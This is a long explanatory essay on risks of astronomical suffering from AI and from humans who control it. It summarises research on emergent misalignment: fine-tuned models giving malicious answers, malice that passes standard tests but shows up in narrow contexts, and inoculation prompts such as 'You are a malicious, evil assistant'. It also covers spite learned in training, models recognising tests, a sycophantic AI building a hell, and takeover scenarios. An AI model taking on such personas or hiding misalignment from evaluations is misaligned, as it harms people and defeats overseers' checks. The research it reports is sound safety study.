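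Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four models whose internals are public. Amplifying individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests models learn malicious characters from ordinary human writing, before anyone fine-tunes them on bad examples.

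Some of these characters may be well equipped for cruelty. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) amplified features for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model made by Meta. The model became much more callous, aggressive and exploitative, but it could still work out what other people feel. Someone who wants to hurt others needs this ability, but an indifferent AI might never use it to cause harm.

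A rival explanation is that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve how it answers questionnaires as different characters. If the assistant still turned villainous, this damage would not be necessary for the effect. The answer could matter for s-risks, because a model with a stable villainous character would presumably be more consistently cruel than one that mixes its characters up.

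The original model's tendencies also seem to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after harmful fine-tuning was broad but varied across questions. The model's internal activity in response to a question before the fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Remedies that leave some misalignment behind

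Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to completely suppress the malice in a model trained on insecure code. They measured only its answers to ordinary questions, however, so the malice may be harder to remove than this result suggests.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that the malice can survive in contexts that resemble the harmful training. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the models general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

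| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o would have passed a standard test even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. Training on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code didn't fully solve the problem either.

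Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the harmful training examples. This is meant to teach the model to behave badly when told to, rather than in general, and developers then leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the single line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions of a similar form could still trigger the malice, even if they had the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own outputs or including written reasoning reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

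Later work has made the remaining risk more predictable but has not removed it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the bad behaviour when the internal state it produces in the model is closer to the one the inoculation instruction produces. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In one comparison, this lowered the misalignment rate from 49% to 21% on questions like those in the harmful data, and from 41% to 17% on other questions.

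### What cruel answers reveal about an AI in power

These experiments weaken the argument that a misaligned AI would almost certainly be indifferent, because they show that training errors can produce recognizably human malice and that developers can miss it. They don't show how likely this is in an AI capable of taking over.

One reason is that the tests measure something much broader than cruelty. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control humans, or if it promotes illegal or unethical acts. Advice to rob a bank counts, even though giving it doesn't require wanting anyone to suffer. Another reason is that a model gives up nothing by writing a cruel answer in a chat, whereas an AI in power would have to keep using resources for cruelty that it could use for its other goals.

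It is also unclear whether the malice would last. In the experiments, it could depend on a few hundred training examples or on the wording of a question, so it looks more like a role than a settled goal. But developers could not have tested the AI in the situation it would face after a takeover, and the work on conditional misalignment shows that an unfamiliar context can bring out a hidden role. If the AI then acted to protect whatever goals it had at that moment, the role could become permanent.

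In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discusses how much one alarming test should change anyone's view of a model. The company considers whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and they may do so without mentioning it. Researchers also often can't tell why a model acted as it did. A cruel sentence could come from imitating a fictional character or from a lasting preference, and only the preference would help researchers much in predicting what the model would do with power.

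Asking a model how harmful it is might help a little. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models to become misaligned and then realigned them. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions. A model trying to hide its goals might answer less honestly.

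### How training could make an AI spiteful

The Center on Long-Term Risk was studying lasting malice before researchers discovered emergent misalignment. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own satisfaction and not as a means to something else. This covers a general wish to harm, a desire for revenge and hatred of a particular group. A spiteful AI that wanted to harm minds capable of suffering would have a reason to create suffering on purpose, though it could also frustrate a rival without causing suffering, for example by wrecking an empty factory.

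Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- An AI that is known to value revenge can get better deals, because others expect it to fight even when fighting is costly. Training alongside other AIs could reward this.
- If developers keep only the AI with the highest score, lowering the others' scores works as well as raising one's own.
- An AI that learns from human examples could copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
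- An AI could generalize badly from training that was mostly harmless. Suppose a group of AIs cooperates in training because each would punish any betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so the punishment never happens and the training never corrects its severity. After training, the first betrayal could set it off.

The proposed remedies would take fairly little effort. Developers could score each AI on its own results instead of its rank against others, replace some zero-sum games with other tasks, and filter examples of vengeful behaviour out of the training data. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful behaviour in those situations.

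It is harder to say whether this would affect an AI that turned out misaligned anyway. If the motives an AI forms early in training become its final goals, developers could make those goals less spiteful, but only if they could predict how early motives develop. If early motives don't matter much, developers would have to choose a less competitive training objective and hope that the AI adopted it instead of only appearing to. An aligned AI with less spite might also get worse deals from its rivals. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is only "moderately more likely" to be good than bad.

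The Center on Long-Term Risk has since turned to experiments. In its review of 2025, it calls malicious personas an alignment failure that is especially worrying from an s-risk perspective. It worked on the original emergent misalignment paper and led work on inoculation prompting. It also tested whether training an AI on constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only what another loses, makes it spiteful in general. This was the most direct test of the 2023 argument, but the Center had not published the results at the time of the review.

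Macé and colleagues note that humans rarely have an unconditional wish to do others great harm, while revenge and hostility towards outsiders are common. If AIs learn spite from people, they may be more likely to direct it at particular victims, such as humans who had tried to shut them down.

### What might happen to surviving humans

Most arguments about misaligned AI suggest that it would kill humans rather than keep them alive to suffer, because people use land and energy and might build a rival AI.

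One way to estimate the probability that an AI has a particular goal is to assume that simpler goals are more likely, with each extra bit needed to describe a goal halving its probability. If a goal that involves conscious human minds takes 200 bits to describe, its probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives of a century each, or 10⁶⁰ years of life. Even if an AI with such a goal filled all those years with suffering, the goal's low probability would reduce the expected amount to about seven months.

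However, the figure of 200 bits is a guess, and reducing it by 20 bits makes the result about a million times larger. The calculation also assumes the AI's goal is chosen at random, but AI systems that go wrong usually pursue something related to what their developers rewarded. Developers reward them largely for tasks that involve people, so a misaligned AI might value something like human approval. It might keep people alive to provide that approval, or replace them with imitations that gave it more reliably and might not be conscious.

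An AI whose goal had nothing to do with people could still keep some of them for a while. Tomasik mentions that it might save specimens or run laboratory experiments before destroying life on Earth. It would also have a reason to take hostages if a rival AI cared about humans. But an AI with even a slight concern for people might leave them the Earth, because one planet would be a tiny share of its resources.

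Simulations are a separate risk and wouldn't necessarily involve anyone alive today. An AI that wanted to understand human psychology would need to simulate humanlike minds, but not copies of particular people. There are probably so many possible human minds that the AI would be unlikely to recreate a specific person by chance.

Survivors would add little to the expected disvalue of a takeover unless the AI copied them or kept them alive far longer than a natural lifetime. Eight billion people suffering for a century would total 8 × 10¹¹ years of suffering. The 10¹⁹ research minds around a single star in the earlier example would exceed this in less than three seconds if each suffered as much as a person. People can certainly suffer, but nobody knows whether those minds could.

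## Sources of suffering under human control

Humans who kept control of AI could forbid painful experiments and the use of workers that suffer, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid. But they would have to care enough to do so, and people often let others suffer when preventing it is expensive or inconvenient. Some people also want things that few AIs would want, such as wildlife on other planets, violent games or revenge on their enemies.

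### What alignment leaves open

An AI that does what its operators intend will try to avoid the harms they care about, but it may cause suffering they are indifferent to. Suppose a company tells its AI to answer customers' complaints as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest method uses a million small programs that feel distress. The AI is still doing what the company wanted if nobody there has considered whether programs can suffer.

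Commercial pressure makes this kind of alignment likely. Developers can train an AI on thousands of examples of good poems or working code, and customers will pay for the result. Nobody has a comparable set of correct decisions about the welfare of every being that can feel, and few customers are asking for one.

An AI aligned with the values of humanity as a whole could also neglect nonhuman suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence programmed to care only about humans, or about sufficiently human-like minds. It could protect every person alive and still be indifferent to suffering in its own subroutines and its simulations of animals.

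The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says that progress on alignment could increase some s-risks. An AI that shared human values might be especially inclined to fill space with sentient life, without necessarily preventing serious suffering in those lives. A reliable AI would also be more useful to anyone who wanted to do harm. But the guide says alignment would probably put people in a better position to think carefully before they settle space, which they couldn't do after a takeover.

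### Digital workers

A civilization spread over many planets would need a lot of routine computing, and people could use digital minds to do it. The guide compares this to slavery. The risk depends largely on how hard it is to design minds that do the work without suffering. People will probably design them that way by default if it is easy, but some owners won't if it makes the workers slower or more expensive.

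Competition could push even owners who care about their workers' well-being to let them suffer. Sotala and Gloor discuss a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which most minds are brain uploads (digital copies of human brains) that work constantly. Happy minds might not be the most productive. If anxious ones got more done, owners who insisted on happy workers would lose business to owners who didn't. All of them might prefer a rule protecting the workers, but each would gain by breaking it unless someone enforced it. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to be generally happy even though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor object that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

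The best evidence of how people might treat digital workers is how they treat farmed animals. Industrialization made many people richer, but it also made factory farming possible. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion a year. In an essay for the Center, Althaus and Gloor conclude that technology's record on the suffering humans inflict on animals is negative. Most people would rather animals didn't suffer, but good values alone haven't been enough to prevent it.

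Psychologists and philosophers have suggested reasons for this that would also apply to digital minds. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people care too much about the near future, become numb to suffering when there are many victims, and feel little responsibility for harm they fail to prevent. Joshua Greene argues that morality evolved to help people cooperate within their own group and defend it against others. Digital workers would be extremely numerous, and most people would probably not think of them as part of their group. They might also be easier to ignore than animals, because a program in a data centre has no face and makes no sound.

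The comparison with animal farming is limited because farmers can't produce a conventional steak without an animal, while much computing work may not need anything that feels. Engineers could also edit the capacity for pain out of a digital mind far more easily than farmers could breed it out of chickens. Some digital workers could ask for better treatment, although their owners might dismiss these requests as imitation of human writing. The precedent therefore shows that people will tolerate suffering on a huge scale when it makes something they want cheaper, but not that digital labour would involve suffering.

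### Games and simulated histories

Simulations that people value for their own sake were the largest source of suffering in Tomasik's estimates for human control. An AI would run simulations to learn something and could stop once it had the answer, but people might want theirs to continue for as long as they enjoyed them.

Computer games give some idea of the possible scale of suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that players normally kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game. If such opponents were conscious, a popular game could contain many times more minds than players, all existing only to be hurt. If a billion players each killed a thousand conscious characters a year, a trillion would die, about 14 times the number of land animals that the meat industry kills each year.

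But game characters don't have to be conscious to be entertaining. A single program could play every character in a battle without feeling what they appear to feel. This route to an s-risk therefore depends on developers creating conscious characters anyway. They might do so by accident, if players demanded characters that remembered what had happened to them and reacted convincingly to fear and loss, and the simplest way to produce this behaviour also produced real feelings. They might also do so deliberately, if some players refused to care about characters they knew weren't conscious.

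Authenticity would matter even more in simulated histories. Someone who wanted to see how ancient Rome developed would need a simulation that included its slaves and plagues, because removing the suffering would change the history. A museum or film studio could use actors or unconscious programs instead, but a historian testing what would have happened if Rome had lost a war might not know which details they could leave out without changing the result.

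### Wild nature on other planets

Many wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators. People could spread this suffering by terraforming other planets and stocking them with wildlife, or by sending microbes to planets where animals might later evolve. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that if nobody protected the animals, each of these planets would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history.

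Few people would have a strong incentive to preserve nature. Biological life takes far more resources than digital life, and an economy run by machines wouldn't need forests. The people most likely to want it are those who value undisturbed nature for its own sake, because a simulation wouldn't satisfy them. Tomasik gave preserved and simulated nature very little weight in his figures.

Animals may already be suffering on planets that no civilization has reached. The Milky Way could contain billions of planets capable of sustaining life, although nobody has found any life on them. According to the guide, future people might not help such animals because they don't care, have other priorities, or fear making things worse. Better forecasting with the help of AI would reduce that fear. It might also make people care more, if they care less about suffering when they believe they can't prevent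 it. But people could go on having other priorities indefinitely. People could already do more to vaccinate wild animals and give them contraceptives, but many would rather leave nature alone.

The suffering of animals on other planets would count toward the total under human control, even though humans hadn't caused it. An AI that mined those planets for raw materials would end this suffering by killing the animals. Human control could therefore look worse in this respect because people had left the planets alone.

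### Sadists with computing power

A few people want others to suffer. Sotala and Gloor mention one of the Columbine shooters, who wrote at length about wanting to torture people, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which punished members for "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture. They also note that whole societies have enjoyed cruelty as entertainment, from Roman gladiator fights to the tormenting of animals in the Middle Ages.

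Today a sadist has to find victims and avoid the police, and the victims eventually die. None of this would limit someone who could create digital minds on a private computer, repair any damage to them and copy them at will. Suppose one person in a million wanted to torture digital minds and had a computer that could run a million of them. With a world population of eight billion, there would be 8,000 torturers and eight billion victims.

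Governments could ban making conscious programs suffer, as they ban cruelty to animals. To enforce the ban, they would need to know which programs were conscious and what people were running on their own machines. That would require either intrusive surveillance or computers designed to block such programs. Neither measure would constrain a sadist who ruled a country.

### Support for eternal punishment

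Many people who would never hurt an innocent person believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Retributivism is the view that such suffering is good in itself, even if it deters nobody. Most people apply this view to a fairly small number of serious offenders and don't want the offenders' suffering to be extreme or permanent.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of how many people want this. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met some other conditions. Participants rated their agreement with three statements in favour of eternal punishment. The researchers counted people as consistent supporters only if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least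 1% of humanity deserves this. The table shows the range of results across countries.

| Statement (paraphrased) | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one for evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer unbearably forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

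More than half of all participants said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, so these participants had many more people in mind than history's worst dictators.

The researchers caution that people answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and that someone rushing through a paid survey might take all of these statements to be about whether evil is bad. The online samples were not representative, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants had passed the checks. The comparison between countries is therefore less trustworthy than the general finding that a sizeable minority says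 it supports eternal torture. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

Sadism explains little of the support for creating hell. The correlation between the two was only 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. Answers to several questions about fanatical attitudes correlated with this support at between 0.26 and 0.37. Most supporters presumably believe they are defending justice, so screening powerful people for sadism would miss many who support creating hell.

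Few of these people would ever build a torture chamber. But the researchers suggest that a powerful AI could make acting on their preference as easy as answering a survey, since it would ask people what they wanted and then do it. This would be dangerous mainly if supporters of eternal punishment didn't need anyone else's consent. Consistent supporters were a minority in all six countries, so they would probably lose a vote. But if humanity divided the galaxy into independent territories, a small group could create a hell in its own territory.

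### Ideological fanaticism

Fanatical movements are the most likely to want such a territory. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including extreme violence. These traits remove the usual limits on retribution, because a fanatic may think everyone who disagrees deserves the worst punishment.

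As historical evidence, the essay lists the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao, and classes fanaticism as a major driver of eight. In its data on all mass violence since 1800, fanatical actors were responsible for about 174 million deaths, or 69% of the total. These classifications involve a lot of judgement, and the writers note that they aren't historians.

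The essay's list covers only killing since 1800, which excludes most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. It also leaves out the killing of animals in factory farms, partly for practical reasons. Greed and indifference, not fanaticism, drove the slave trades and factory farming. The essay defends its focus by arguing that advanced technology will let powerful people get what they want, so intentional harm will come to outweigh accidental harm. But factory farming grew with technology, although hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer. Although the list is good evidence that fanatics cause deliberate mass killing, it is weak evidence that they would cause more suffering than indifferent people would.

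A reader's comment on the forum version of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that confident, seemingly rational worldviews can also be dangerous when their followers believe them to be benevolent and universal. The commenter cites Indonesia in 1965–66, where killers murdered between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers, which saw themselves as defending freedom.

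The step from massacres to astronomical suffering is much more speculative. Some religious fanatics might try to make scripture come true by building a hell for unbelievers, though according to the essay, no serious theologian appears ever to have advocated this and most believers would call it blasphemy. An overly sycophantic AI might create a hell without being told to, if its user expected to find one. Secular fanatics could also build one for "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries". Members of either kind of movement might compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new enemies, so the punishment might continue after the original enemies were gone.

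Fanatics could cause an s-risk even if they controlled only 1% of the accessible universe. Such a regime might be very hard to remove. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it took foreign armies to overthrow the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance could make revolt even harder, and a dictator who had uploaded his brain might never die. Foreign armies would be less likely to intervene if planets were easier to defend than to attack, or if other governments doubted that the regime's digital victims could suffer.

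One proposed safeguard is to build AI that follows what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This could help when people have never considered whether programs feel pain. It might also change a fanatic's mind, since many fanatical beliefs rest on factual errors. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a terrorist group wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be wise enough to aim it at deeper moral principles and include the rest of humanity in the process.

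*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives two reasons to doubt this. A fanatical group could steal the technology without acquiring the wisdom. Fanatics may also wish to become more devout rather than better informed, so an AI that helped them become the people they wanted to be would make them worse. Whether the safeguard works depends on how its designers define improvement. A procedure that requires people to consider evidence against their beliefs could moderate some fanatics, but they would have strong reason to reject it.

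### Reasons to expect less suffering

Most people aren't fanatics or sadists, and cruelty is usually a means to something else. Sotala and Gloor discuss a 2017 essay by Ben West, who argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". In his view, people keep animals in factory farms because it is the most efficient way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells becomes more efficient, the same desire for efficiency could end the farms, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. But that desire also created the farms, and West accepts that it could still lead to game worlds full of sentient characters. His argument therefore depends on painless methods being the most efficient.

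Moral progress could reduce these risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites long-term improvements in human health and life satisfaction, and people's growing concern for beings unlike themselves. But this concern helps only if people act on it. Philosophers argued for animal rights throughout the decades when factory farming expanded most.

Humans who keep control can also correct their mistakes. Tomasik expects people to recognize and fix a simulation that has gone badly wrong, provided they can still shut it down. This is an advantage over an AI takeover, but only if people can detect the suffering and reach where it is happening. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the distances could make later coordination very difficult if people settle space before they have thought carefully about their values.

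People may also be happier than their circumstances suggest. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of slum dwellers in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. The slum dwellers took pleasure in their families and prayers, which an owner would not have to provide for digital workers. The study also focused mainly on satisfaction, and people who are satisfied with their lives can still suffer.

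Carl Shulman has offered a more theoretical reason for optimism. Civilizations might devote some of their resources to minds designed to feel as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Their pleasure and suffering could outweigh all other pleasure and suffering in the universe. Since more people would want to create the happy minds, even weak benevolence could leave the world with far more happiness than suffering. His argument assumes that intense pleasure and intense suffering take the same amount of energy to produce.

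Shulman's argument is about the balance between happiness and suffering, not the amount of suffering. If a civilization spent 1% of its resources on extreme pleasure and 0.1% on extreme suffering, happiness would outweigh suffering ten to one, but there would still be an astronomical number of victims. The forecast by Althaus and Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk is also about the balance. They expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They think most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely but extremely good futures, and that the typical future is less likely to be positive. Both arguments could reassure a classical utilitarian, but they would not reassure someone with a suffering-focused view, which prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness.

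### Superintelligence as a cure

Several of the dangers above exist because no one has the power to stop them. Owners who treat their workers well are at a disadvantage against competitors who don't, governments can't see what every sadist is doing, and nobody can protect animals on billions of planets. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could solve such problems if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world order. With the right values, it could end the competition that rewards overwork, protect digital minds from their owners and intervene in nature without causing new disasters. A world government, or a humanity that shared the same values, could do some of this too, but Sotala and Gloor don't expect either soon.

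A superintelligence would need enormous power to prevent suffering, and that power could also make a mistake permanent. Sotala and Gloor describe a scenario in which a superintelligence gives every person a planet without rules and protects people who torture others there, because its creators told it to. Whether a superintelligence prevents suffering or protects those who cause it depends on its instructions, and the people who write them may overlook the suffering of animals and programs, as people often do.

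It is also unclear how long humans should be able to change those instructions. If they can always change them, the protection lasts only as long as people support it, and a fanatical government could end it. Taking that ability away from humans at some point would itself be a form of AI takeover, even if a benevolent one.

A limited version would avoid part of this problem. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions systems of government that include people with very different views but restrict which outcomes they may choose. A superintelligence could enforce a few prohibitions, such as a ban on torturing any mind that can feel, and leave all other decisions to humans. People who disagree about almost everything else might accept such a ban. They would still have to agree on which minds can feel, and a ban that covered only humans would leave most digital workers, game characters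 and simulated animals unprotected.

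## AI systems that almost share human values

People who want a superintelligence to prevent suffering have to give it some idea of what suffering is, and getting this almost right could be worse than failing completely. A paperclip maximizer would create minds only if it needed them for something else. An AI aimed at human values would create minds because people value them, and many would be creatures that people sympathize with. If the AI had a slightly wrong idea of what was good for them, it could make enormous numbers of them suffer.

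Tomasik makes this argument on his website, Reducing Suffering. Human values also change between generations, but he worries less about that because basic instincts would stop most people from ever wanting as much suffering as possible. An AI without human psychology would not have these instincts.

Concern for others already backfires on a small scale. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to free them, and this demand has led hunters to catch the released birds and sell them again. Tomasik observes that nobody would trap birds to sell for release if nobody cared about animals. He presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes today, but doubts that the same would be true of concern in a powerful AI that almost shared human values.

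### A flipped sign and a failed utopia

In Tomasik's most extreme example, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect mathematical description of what humanity values, called V. Its creators tell it to maximize V, but a cosmic ray hits the computer and changes V to −V. The AI then uses its perfect description of human values to make V as low as possible. By definition, the result is the worst possible outcome in the part of the universe the AI can reach.

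Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting computer memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays. Programmers also make sign errors, but separate teams could write out the goal independently and compare their versions. As a real-life example, he cites an email that told John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, to change his password. A member of the campaign's IT staff called the email "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake helped hackers get into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

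In the other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it creates are a bit abnormal. Many of the creatures might suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia, even though no sign was flipped. Gloor gives a similar example in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, where an AI creates as many minds as possible in conditions that don't reliably make them happy.

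SignFlip would be far worse than MisconfiguredMinds, because the AI would be trying to create suffering. Tomasik thinks MisconfiguredMinds, where the suffering is incidental, would involve vastly less of it for the same number of minds. But SignFlip requires a stranger coincidence. A participant in the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* points out that nearly everything about the AI would have to be right except the sign. If its description of human values were crude, reversing it wouldn't produce the worst outcome for humans, and the AI might use people as fuel and building material.

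MisconfiguredMinds is easier to imagine, but it would also require people to want vast numbers of new minds and to be unable to stop the AI once they saw the results. The AI would presumably notice that its creatures were miserable, but that wouldn't help if it cared only about its own faulty definition of happiness.

Even a small error in an AI system's goal could have large effects. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the goal developers specify is usually only a proxy for what they want. Under strong optimization, improving the score on the proxy can make the result worse for the developers, and in some mathematical models it can get worse without limit. But a result can be terrible by most people's values without involving suffering, as an empty universe would be.

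### When concern for suffering makes things worse

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether giving an AI concern for suffering could increase expected suffering. He supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. An AI that cares about suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, but if its concern flipped into the opposite, it would create all the suffering possible.

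Let p be the probability of a flip, and count the maximum possible suffering as 1. If the AI has no concern for suffering, expected suffering is 0.000001. If it has that concern, expected suffering is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Giving the AI concern for suffering therefore increases expected suffering if p is greater than one in a million.

This happens because there is little suffering compared with what is possible, so there is far more room to increase it than to reduce it. By contrast, someone who wants to maximize something rare has much to gain and little to lose. Most futures contain hardly any paperclips, so an AI that accidentally minimized them would remove very few, while one that maximized them could make astronomical numbers.

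The threshold of one in a million depends on three assumptions. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Default suffering, as a share of the maximum | Share of this that concern prevents | Share of the maximum that a flip creates | Flip probability above which concern backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | All | All | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | Half | All | 1 in 2 million |
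| 1 in a million | All | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand |
| 1 in a thousand | All | All | 1 in a thousand |
| 1 in a billion | All | All | 1 in a billion |

The calculation also assumes that an AI without this added concern could never produce the flipped outcome. But ordinary human values already oppose suffering, so an AI that had them would be dangerous if the sign of its values flipped, even without the added concern. For such an AI, p should include only the extra risk from the added concern. That concern could also make a flip more severe. If campaigners persuaded people to care about insects, for example, a flipped AI might torment astronomical numbers of insects too.

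A similar problem could arise in MisconfiguredMinds. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human. By their values, a universe of badly configured cows could contain more suffering than one of badly configured people. Tomasik warns that this calculation is crude, because the computing power needed to simulate a brain may depend on something other than its number of neurons.

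The safest moral view to give an AI depends on the kind of error. Negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, has the same worst outcome as classical utilitarianism, so accidentally reversing the AI's goal would be equally disastrous under either. A view that valued only happiness would be safer against this error, because the AI would then remove happiness without trying to create suffering. In MisconfiguredMinds, however, negative utilitarianism would be safest, because the AI would not aim to fill the universe with minds.

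Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether this consideration makes concern for suffering harmful overall. He suspects such concern does a lot of good among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure that developers should try to specify it explicitly in an AI. The calculation is most useful for showing how much depends on very small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

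### How alignment effort affects the risk

If nobody tried to align AI with human values, the result might be something like a paperclip maximizer, and near-miss risk would be almost zero. The risk would also be zero with perfect alignment, so it is highest somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, where tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and peaks at some rate between them.

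A bit more alignment research could raise or lower near-miss risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows where the peak is. Companies already train AI systems to follow human preferences, so we are no longer starting from zero alignment effort. The kind of research matters as well as the amount. Two projects that cost the same could have opposite effects if one taught an AI more about human values and the other made its errors less dangerous. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses could probably do more good by supporting the second kind of project than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

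The curve shows only near-miss risk, so it can rise while total expected suffering falls. Suppose more research raises the expected suffering from near misses from 5 units to 15, but lowers the expected suffering from indifferent AIs from 100 units to 60. Near-miss risk triples, but the total falls from 105 to 75.

Near misses may also be less harmful than other outcomes. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid creating animals that get eaten alive, while nothing in a paperclip maximizer's goals would stop it from simulating such animals in research. An AI that misunderstood sentience might create far fewer minds than a fully aligned one, and so perhaps cause less suffering. Tomasik says it isn't obvious whether near misses involve more total risk than a paperclip maximizer or a fully aligned AI.

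Gloor thinks that alignment work makes failures more likely to be near misses, but that the vast majority of near misses would cause no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI. A few could be exceptionally bad, and estimates of near-miss risk should focus on those.

### What human survival would tell us

One commenter on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* predicts that if humans survive the arrival of powerful AI, they will most likely live under a single dominant AI that narrowly missed alignment and caused a great deal of suffering.

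Another commenter objects that most failed attempts at alignment would kill everyone. The AI might learn to maximize a reward signal, or training might accidentally give it completely alien goals. An AI would keep people alive only if its goals included the complicated concept of a person, and neither failure would be likely to preserve that concept. The commenter concludes that if humans are still alive, alignment has probably succeeded.

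This is an application of Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability in light of evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment succeeds, that humans always survive if it does, and that they have a 5% chance of surviving if it fails. The probability that the AI is misaligned, given that humans survive, is then:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.025 ÷ 0.525 ≈ 4.8%

The other side rejects these inputs. They think full alignment is a tiny target, and that near misses produce partial success, in which an AI keeps people alive but deprives them of something essential. Human values have many parts, and missing one or two might make life bad. If full alignment is very unlikely and partial success is fairly common, survival is weak evidence that things have gone well. The table shows how much the result depends on the inputs.

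| Chance that alignment succeeds | Chance of survival if it fails | Chance that the AI is misaligned if humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% |

Bayes' rule can't settle the dispute, because the two commenters disagree about how large the range of partly successful outcomes is compared with the range of fully successful ones. Neither offers evidence for a particular size.

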